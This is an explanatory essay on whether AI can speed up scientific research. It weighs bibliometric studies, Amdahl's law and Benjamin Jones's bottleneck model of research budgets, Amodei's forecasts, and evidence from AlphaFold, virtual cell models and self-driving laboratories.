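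Johannes Kepler's work on Mars shows what a science could lose if its models were too flexible. His best model with a circular orbit disagreed with the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He refused to ignore the gap and eventually concluded that the orbit is an ellipse. A sufficiently flexible model would have fit the observations, so he would have had no discrepancy to explain.

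This mechanism applies to AI that fits patterns in data, and less clearly to AI that proposes and tests theories, as the psychology system AUTO-PSYCH did. A better hurricane forecast can save lives even if it doesn't improve the theory of storms, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that more accurate prediction may be all people want in weather forecasting or in making new materials.

### Scientists who use AI

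The largest study so far of AI's effects on science appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Its preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began to lead projects 1.37 years earlier.

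To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues had a program place each paper at a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that people were using a popular result separately and not building a new field around it. The best explanation the researchers found was that scientists tend to use AI where data are plentiful, and there is often little data on the origins of natural phenomena.

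These figures don't show that science would publish three times as much, or go three times as fast, if every scientist used AI. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found the gap when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

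The second mistaken conclusion is that AI has made science 4.63% narrower. That figure comes from comparing two groups of papers, and the AI group made up less than 1% of the total. A narrow group of papers makes science as a whole narrower only if it draws people away from other topics. That may well happen because AI brings so many citations, but comparing samples can't show that it has. The study also mostly covers older methods, and its results for generative AI are preliminary.

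### Language models and the flood of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They looked for statistical signs of AI writing in the abstracts and compared scientists' output before and after the first such sign with that of similar scientists who showed none. After the first sign, output rose by 36.2% in an archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% in one for biology and 59.8% in one for social science. Scientists with Asian names who worked in Asia gained most, up to 89.3%, presumably because many of them had been writing in a second language.

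Part of that rise is good. If a Korean chemist no longer has to spend a month writing a paper in English, results that already existed can reach other researchers. But the same change has made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Among papers without signs of AI use, those in more complex language were more likely to pass peer review and appear in a journal or conference, but among papers with such signs, the more complex ones were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Editors who used polished prose as a rough filter can no longer do so, and they now have more papers to read.

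The reversal shows which AI-assisted papers tend to be weak, but not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average or that the extra ones added nothing to knowledge. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, and a preprint from the spring of 2024 had little time to reach a journal before the study ended. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a causal effect. An author about to post several papers has more reason to seek AI help with the writing, and there are more chances to detect it, so some of the increase in output may have caused the apparent adoption.

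The study also gives some support to the hope that AI will help scientists read more widely, rather than send them all to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached the physics and mathematics archive through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to those who came through Google. They also chose newer and less-cited work. Authors who had adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer.

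The shift is small, though, and scientists can cite a paper without learning from it. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the analysis included only references that the researchers could confirm as real, and they are studying invented ones separately. Wider citation is also consistent with the narrower range of topics that Hao and colleagues found, because a biologist can cite a broader set of papers while working on the same popular protein as many others.

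### Which claims of acceleration survive

The objection is most damaging to claims that treat output as progress. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, describing the system as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure presumably multiplies some 200 million predicted structures by the five years a student might once have spent on each. But most of the proteins were not worth five years of work, so no university would have funded most of those doctorates. AlphaFold saved biologists a great deal of work on the proteins they cared about, which was a real advance, but it did not move biology forward by a billion years of research. OpenAI's count of 722 manuscripts also measures output.

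Forecasts that count advances directly are less open to this objection. Karnofsky's PASTA has to speed up science by definition, so a machine that only produced more papers would not qualify. Amodei bases his forecast on the rate of major discoveries, which more weak papers would not raise. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas company leaders are forecasting something very different. The comment is fair, but it does not answer the essay's reasons for thinking that institutions could waste even good results. People who expect better AI still have to explain why its discoveries would get noticed.

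A tool that solves a defined problem, such as finding a battery material that conducts better, produces something people can test and use without reading the literature, and a company that makes better batteries doesn't need citations. AI research inside an AI company is also largely free of the pressure to publish, since the company can see whether its next model is better. The paradox of more output without more progress is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's forecasts about automating its own research. It is stronger evidence against a general speed-up of university science, where careers depend on papers and errors can persist for years.

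Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a slowdown is certain, and they expect scientific norms to catch up in the long run. They recommend AI tools that find errors in scientific code over tools that write more literature reviews. Hao and colleagues would like AI to help scientists collect new kinds of data, because the topics that AI now neglects often have little data to analyse. For many of those topics, scientists would first have to build an instrument or run an experiment.

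## How one slow step limits the whole of research

Building an instrument or running an experiment takes time, and cleverer scientists can't always speed it up. Amodei takes this problem seriously, even though his forecast for biology is bold. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of some input. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei thinks people should study the marginal returns to intelligence by asking which other inputs a task needs and which will run short once intelligence is abundant.

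His list of limiting factors has five entries:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could generally forecast the paths of three bodies pulling on one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
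- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has limited the benefits even of elevators.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation uses some minimum of energy.

Amodei expects the effects of superior intelligence to fall between two extremes, in a messy mixture that varies by field. He thinks it would run into these limits and so would not transform the world within days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little.

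Critics who put more weight on the limits rely on the premises that some steps in research will stay slow however capable AI becomes, and that doing more of the other steps can't make up for the slow ones. If both are true, further improvements in AI must at some point stop adding much to the speed of research. That point could come after research has become twice as fast or a thousand times as fast, so the objection needs a numerical estimate of the speedup.

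### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the simplest way to get such numbers in 1967. His reasoning was about computers that divide a calculation among several processors, but it applies to any job made up of steps.

Suppose that a research project takes one unit of time. A fraction *p* of it goes on thinking, which here includes reading, planning, analysing results and writing. The remaining 1 − *p* goes on experiments. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the thinking takes *p*/*s* and the whole project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

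speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a four-year project with three years of thinking and one year of experiments, *p* is 75%. Amodei's range for the speed of powerful AI is ten to a hundred times human speed. If AI thinks ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.3 years, a speed-up of 3.1. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.03 years, a speed-up of 3.9, and finishes only about three months sooner. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the year of experiments, so the speed-up can never exceed 4.

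If AI speeds up only the thinking, a project can be finished in a tenth of the time only if thinking originally took up at least 90% of it. At exactly 90%, the thinking would have to take no time, while at 95%, AI that thinks 19 times as fast would be enough.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a more powerful computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, Amodei's datacenter could start thousands of projects. Each would take at least a year, but far more could finish each year if there were enough laboratories to run the experiments.

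Amodei's forecast depends on this. He believes that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many of them in parallel. He also accepts that experiments involve an unavoidable delay and that researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. If a treatment required five discoveries in a fixed order, each a project like the one above, it would take 20 years today and at least five with infinitely fast thinking, no matter how many laboratories worked on it.

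### A model of a research budget

Amdahl's law also leaves out money. A laboratory that pays less for thinking can pay for more experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offers a model that accounts for this. It treats research in any field as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, growing cells and analysing data. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

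Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the fraction of tasks that machines can do (the automation share), how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how far a shortage of one task's output makes the output of the others useless (complementarity). Jones represents complementarity with a number, θ (theta).

To combine the tasks, he raises each task's output to the power θ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. As θ falls, the smallest outputs count for more. When θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each output.

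Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Suppose that two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5. The harmonic average rises only to 2 / (1 + 1/100), or 1.98, and it would stay below 2 even if the machine became a million times better.

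Amdahl's law is also a case of θ = −1. A job's total time is the sum of the times for its steps, and each step's time is one divided by its speed, so the overall speed is a harmonic average of the steps' speeds.

Jones's imaginary laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make as much progress as possible. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. In his main examples, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of spending. In official figures, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, but much of the other third goes on buildings and materials.

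### How much progress very capable machines would add

Suppose every research machine becomes infinitely productive at the tasks machines already do, while people keep all of theirs. With θ at −1, the machines' share of spending, one third, is also their share of what holds progress back. Removing that obstacle multiplies progress by 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, just as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to people's tasks. Those tasks receive 1.5 times as much money as before, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again, for a total gain of 2.25 times.

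Infinitely good machines would therefore only slightly more than double the rate of progress. Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their present tasks and the machines are infinitely productive at everything else, the gain is

1 / (⅔ρ)²

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, ρ is 0.75, ⅔ρ is 0.5 and the gain is 4. If it takes over 90%, ρ is 0.1, ⅔ρ is 1/15 and the gain is 225.

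The table also gives results for less perfect machines, calculated from Jones's full formula. As in his examples, machines start out doing half of all research tasks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
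| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

In the top row, making machines infinitely productive instead of ten times as productive adds very little. Automating more human tasks adds much more, provided the machines are good at them. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do is likely to matter more than how well it does a few of them.

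He takes a tenfold gain as his threshold for transformative AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised the rate of economic growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. A tenfold gain requires ⅔ρ to be about 0.32, which makes ρ about 0.47. So AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks before a tenfold gain is possible, however good it is at them. Machines need to be about 100 times as productive as now if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, and about 10 times if it takes over 80%.

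The bottom row applies to a system like Karnofsky's PASTA, which would leave no research task to people. Even then, the rate of progress would rise only 2.25-fold if machines did the new tasks no better than they do their present ones. (This matches the top-right figure by coincidence.) For a tenfold gain, machines would also have to become about 4.4 times as productive.

These figures also overstate AI's effect, because they assume that all research machines improve together. A better language model does not make a particle accelerator collect data faster. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely productive at only those, this removes only a sixth of the constraint on the laboratory's output, and the gain falls from 2.25 to 1 / (5/6)², or 1.44.

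A gain by a factor of 1.44 would raise American productivity growth from about 1.8% a year to 2.6%. After 150 years at the higher rate, people would be roughly 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the lower rate. Jones calls AI with effects of this size "economically meaningful", which he regards as a much easier standard to meet than transformative.

The table shows only immediate gains. If each advance makes the next one harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips and for the whole economy, the acceleration fades as research progresses.

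In the model, AI could enormously multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design by taking over almost every task, but it might only modestly speed up drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments. Jones concludes that if θ is −1 and computers can do less than half of what human researchers do now, Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not speed up progress tenfold.

### The double bottleneck

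Better research in a few fields may still do little for the economy as a whole. Jones worked on this problem earlier with Philippe Aghion and the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). The paper starts from an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so activities that haven't improved make up more of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth is constrained by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

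In his talk, Jones uses farms and restaurants as examples. A combine harvester brings in millions of pounds of corn a day, a job that once needed huge numbers of people, so corn is now cheap. A restaurant still needs a cook and waiters, much as it did fifty years ago, and people spend far more on eating out than on computers.

Aghion and colleagues modeled an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. In their model, growth settles at a steady rate even though the economy comes ever closer to full automation, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are indispensable and expensive. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

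In Jones's "double bottleneck", slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy that uses their results. For example, an economy might have two equally important sectors whose productivity combines as a harmonic average. If research makes one 100 times as productive and the other only 1.2 times, the average rises to 2 / (1/100 + 1/1.2), or about 2.4 times its original level. The gain would be larger if workers could move to the slow sector, but still far below 100 times. Jones thinks health works in a similar way. A person depends on many organs, so even if one disease is completely cured, others still limit how long people live.

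He cites the history of computing as evidence. Over about fifty years, the amount of calculation that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10¹⁷, and computers have spread into almost every workplace. Total factor productivity roughly tripled in the same period. Guzey and colleagues' doubts about that measure apply here too, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large. The comparison is strong evidence that huge progress in one technology need not produce similar progress in the economy. It is weaker evidence about AI that could take over most human tasks, because computers have never done that.

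Charles Jones has since studied the same problem with Christopher Tonetti. According to Balsinde (2026), who summarised a talk about their work, making software infinitely productive at the tasks it does today would raise economic output by only about 2%. Output grows substantially only once machines have taken over most of the other tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix (a standard step in analysing data) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects modest effects on growth in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly.

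Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about bottlenecks largely explains why economists and AI researchers make such different forecasts. But people who accept that bottlenecks matter can still disagree about how soon machines will remove them. In Charles Jones's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

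### Where the value of θ comes from

Benjamin Jones's results are sensitive to θ. If it is −½ instead of −1, infinitely productive machines multiply progress by 3.4 without taking over any human tasks, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over only about 30% of them. If θ is extremely negative, so that the slowest task alone sets the pace, the same machines multiply progress by 1.5, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over 85% of human tasks. If θ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling on the gain.

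The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields. They estimated how the success of a team's work depends on its individual members and found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. This means that a team's weaker members affect the outcome more than its stronger ones.

That study varied the people in a team, not the machines. Jones says that the same analytic principles apply, and they may, but he is extrapolating a long way from the estimate. The best scientist in a team might be several times as productive as the worst, while the model concerns machines that become a hundred times or infinitely more productive. A weak colleague may also do damage that a weak machine doesn't, for example because other members of the team are too polite to redo the colleague's work.

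Jones also argues from the history of research tools. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him his whole life. His computer does it in a minute, but economists haven't come to understand the economy thousands of times faster. He sees the same pattern in astronomy, where telescopes far surpass the human eye but dark matter remains a mystery. He concedes in the talk, however, that it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

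The history rules out a θ of 1, where one very good tool could speed up all of research, but it is weak evidence for choosing between milder possibilities. Suppose that calculation once took 5% of research spending and then became free. By Jones's formula, progress would rise by 11% if θ is −1 and by 17% if it is −½. Economic historians couldn't tell those apart, but the choice between them changes the share of human tasks that AI must take over for a tenfold gain from about half to under a third.

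Jones suggests estimating θ more directly by deliberately making some parts of a research task better or worse and measuring how much the final result changes. Researchers could do this with a benchmark like PaperBench, published in 2025, which tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides that work into 8,316 parts that examiners can grade separately. Ordinary test scores can't be used to estimate θ because they are arithmetic averages. A rocket would score 98% on such a test if 2% of its systems failed, even though it might not fly.

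### Progress per dollar and waiting time

Amdahl's law is about elapsed time, while Jones's model is about how much progress each dollar buys. Suppose a project spends $6 million on people and $3 million on machines. If the machines become infinitely productive, the model implies that progress per dollar rises by a factor of 2.25, so the same progress costs $4 million instead of $9 million. But the project will still take three years if that is how long the researchers must wait for mice to age.

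In the model, doubling a laboratory's budget doubles its rate of progress. That is reasonable if the money can pay for twice as many experiments side by side, but not if each experiment depends on the last. Half of the argument for the 2.25-fold gain was that the laboratory could move money from machines to people, and when experiments must run in series, as in long studies of patients, the extra people might have nothing to do but wait. Amdahl's law is a better guide to research of this kind, and the share of time spent on experiments matters more than their share of the cost.

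The fixed budget could also make the model too pessimistic. If each dollar of research buys more than twice as much progress, governments and companies may well spend more. Doubling the budget would raise the gain from a factor of 2.25 to 4.5. Jones holds wages constant, which he defends on the grounds that research makes up only about 3% of the economy. But if many laboratories competed for people who could run experiments, those people's wages would presumably rise.

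### New tasks and obsolete ones

Jones's list of tasks stays the same as machines take over more of it, but real research changes when new tools arrive. Some changes add work for people, as Jones acknowledges, citing economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of his paper. Computing transformed several main tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the field's important work, partly because new tools create new human tasks. Aghion and colleagues mention that, in the economy at large, people might invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. If science worked like that, the automated share of tasks could stay constant through decades of improvement in AI.

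Tasks can also disappear. A good enough computer model of the liver might make certain animal tests unnecessary, so nobody would have to automate them. On a fixed list of tasks, such a test counts as a permanent obstacle. Amodei's answer to the objection depends largely on such changes.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first. Over time, he writes, "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", though some of them, such as physical laws, never go away. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build a bigger accelerator to collect data that physicists lack. Better science might also make human trials cheaper or less necessary.

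He also complains that people misunderstand what he means by AI in biology, imagining a tool for analysing data and objecting that it can't produce better data. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents new methods of measurement and directs the laboratory, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. This answers the objection about data, but an AI that directs a technician has taken over only the planning, and the technician's work is still a human task in Jones's model.

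For intelligence to route around the other factors in that model, at least one of three things has to happen.

One route to a tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least half of the human tasks. Jones assumes that people are equally productive at all their tasks, so the laboratory in his model spends equal labour on each one, and half of the tasks means half of researchers' working hours. If biologists spend more than half of their hours on work that software can't do, this route has to wait for laboratory automation.

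Alternatively, people could get more out of the tasks they keep, for example by choosing better experiments. Jones rules this out by holding human productivity fixed. In his formula, if machines are infinitely productive, the gain is proportional to how productive people are at their remaining tasks. If AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, the gain would be capped at 4 with human productivity fixed, but laboratories could reach 10 by learning as much from two experiments as they used to learn from five. Amodei has some evidence that ingenuity matters this much. The same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries in biology, which suggests that skill counts for more than the number of experiments.

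The third possibility is that thinking could replace experiments instead of merely improving them, which would raise θ to zero or above. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, examine this possibility for the whole economy, which they divide into physical production and work that can be done virtually. As long as each needs the other, the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI improves. If intelligence can substitute for physical work, or new technology turns physical tasks into virtual ones, adding more AI can keep increasing output even when physical production is fixed. Their main scenario assumes that each needs the other, but they present this as an empirical question.

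Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 2.25 or 4 as a permanent ceiling, because those figures describe research as people organise it now. But a forecast with a date comes true only if workarounds arrive in time, and the lack of proof that a bottleneck is permanent doesn't show that they will.

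Finding a workaround is itself research, with slow steps of its own. Before biologists can trust a dish of cells in place of an animal, they have to compare the two, and the comparison takes as long as the animal experiment. Suppose AI speeds up biology fourfold for five years while scientists develop such methods, giving them 20 years of progress. To reach 50 years of progress within a decade, which is the bottom of Amodei's range, they would have to go six times as fast as today for the other five years. To reach 100, they would have to go 16 times as fast.

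## Whether simulation and automated laboratories remove the experimental limit

Many scientists say they already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published in September 2026, includes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them about seven hours a week, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

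Google ran the study with MIT and has an interest in the result, since it sells AI tools and is investing in automated laboratories. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have reached too many frequent users of AI. The 44% figure also makes the results look more dramatic than they are. Nearly a quarter of the researchers named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble that it did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

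Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output. In biology, verifying a prediction can mean running the experiment people hoped to avoid.

People who expect AI to overcome this limit suggest replacing experiments with simulations, letting machines choose and run the experiments, or sharing automated laboratories over the internet.

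### When a model can replace an experiment

Scientists use experiments both to narrow down a list of candidates and to establish that one of them works. A model can help a great deal with the first job even if most of its predictions are wrong. Suppose one molecule in a hundred blocks a certain protein. A chemist who tests molecules at random will need about a hundred tests to find one that works. If one in ten of the molecules a model selects works, the chemist will need only about ten tests, though each will take as long as before.

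A model replaces the test altogether only if people act on its answer without checking it. That is reasonable when the new case resembles many that scientists have already measured, blind trials have shown how often the model is wrong, and the model flags its low-confidence answers. It also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A chemist might accept a 5% error rate in choosing what to make next week, but not in deciding whether a compound is poisonous.

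Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which AI helped choose which drugs to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). He picked two, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent for proposing hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and the five had been divided at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Finding out which drugs worked also still required testing all five.

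Co-Scientist's best-known success has the same limitation. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. When he described the unpublished problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked his team's answer first. Starting with that answer could have saved the team years, but Penadés knew it was right only because his team had already done the work.

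### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold comes closest to replacing an experiment outright. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that determining one protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, biologists had solved about 130,000 distinct structures, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew. CASP, a blind assessment of structure predictions, scores them out of 100, and its assessors treat 90 as equivalent to an experiment. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged above 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

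Hill and Stein found that the number of protein structures biologists solved in the laboratory hardly changed up to early 2024, which suggests that AlphaFold's predictions did not simply replace experiments. They also found little sign that biologists were moving to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but they cite another 2026 study, by Qian, which found that researchers did turn away from well-predicted proteins.

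Biologists were instead using the predictions inside their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, a common method, a rough starting model of the protein helps researchers turn the measurements into a structure. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the use of such starting models rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no similar solved structure. By the end of the period, more than half of those structures relied on a model derived from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein warn that this doesn't prove the experiments were still necessary, because experts with secure jobs may simply prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

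Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than other structural biologists. Their publication rates were only 2.5% higher, and laboratories' publication rates were 5.1% higher. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report. The increase among users is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total if other biologists solved fewer structures, or if AlphaFold adopters were becoming more productive anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce the influence of this second possibility, but their results still show only an association.

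Hill and Stein describe a prediction that led to further experiments. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how zebrafish sperm and eggs fuse. Her laboratory had found an essential protein on the egg, called Bouncer, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which had not been solved. From this, her team suspected that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The prediction saved them from having to solve Tmem81's structure, but it couldn't show what happens when a sperm meets an egg, so they ran more experiments to test their hypothesis.

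To measure the wider effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with the roughly 8% that did. Papers on other aspects of the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and by more than 35% by 2024. Some of this relative increase may be research redirected from the solved proteins, which the comparison can't separate from new research. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) likewise reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 appeared.

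Hill and Stein found no increase in early-stage tests of potential drugs against the newly predicted proteins in the first three years. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, but the result makes sense. Before chemists look for a molecule that blocks a protein, biologists have to establish that blocking it would help a patient. AlphaFold removed one bottleneck but not this one, much as Jones's model of research would predict.

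### Virtual cells and simple baselines

To predict what blocking a protein would do, biologists need to model a cell, which is much more complicated than one molecule. A virtual cell model takes a description of a cell and predicts how its gene activity will change when somebody switches off a gene or adds a drug. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls such models a new frontier that emerged in 2025. If they worked well enough, scientists could run many experiments on a computer without waiting for cells to grow.

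The tests so far are discouraging. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods at predicting the effects of altering one or two genes. None of the seven did better. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), researchers at the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

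A simple method might predict the average response in its training data, whichever gene the experimenter has altered. It can score well because most genes barely react. Suppose a cell has 10,000 active genes and switching one off changes the activity of 50 others. A program that predicts no change is correct for 99.5% of the genes but useless to a biologist, who wants to know about the 50 that changed. *VCBench* (2026), a framework for testing such models, notes that simple methods can agree well with the data overall yet make large errors about which genes are affected. Deep-learning models score better on some measures designed to test the response specific to the altered gene.

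More than 1,200 teams entered the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, in 2025. The models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", according to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, although they had improved significantly at distinguishing the effects of different alterations and at identifying the affected genes. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as unresolved. The 2026 contest, described in the Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), sets a harder and more useful task. Competitors must predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines, knowing only what the unaltered cells look like, and the organisers supply no training set.

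AlphaFold could learn from half a century of solved structures, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. The effects of genetic changes are harder to predict because the same change can affect two types of cell differently, and laboratories measure different genes with different procedures. Better AI may not overcome these problems, because much of the missing data would have to come from experiments that nobody has done. In the related field of DNA modeling, Stanford HAI reports that a model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed one with 40 billion.

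AI can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary even without a good model of a whole cell. The drug company Sanofi told CNA that an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, and saved at least a year. This is the company's own account, but skipping a study this way is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

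A self-driving laboratory still relies on experiments, but it is designed to get more information from each one and to run them without waiting for people. Suppose the goal is a stronger glue made from five ingredients. The software starts with a few measured recipes and fits a model that estimates the strength of every other recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks a recipe that looks strong or whose result would add a lot of information. Robots mix the glue, an instrument pulls two glued plates apart to test the bond, and the software adds the result to its data and picks again.

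Researchers often report the benefit as an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs divided by the number the laboratory needs to get an equally good result. If random testing takes 120 recipes and the laboratory takes 20, the factor is 6. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), Adesiji and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and found a median factor of 6. The factor tended to rise with the number of ingredients or settings, because random testing is very unlikely to find a good result when there are many combinations.

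A factor of 6 doesn't mean that science goes six times as fast. The factor is often measured against random testing, and experienced chemists do better than that. It also measures the reduction in experiments, not in time. If experiments took up half of a project's time and the laboratory needed a sixth as many, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Musslick and colleagues add that software for choosing experiments relies on assumptions that may be false, and that in some simulations random choices beat choices based on theory.

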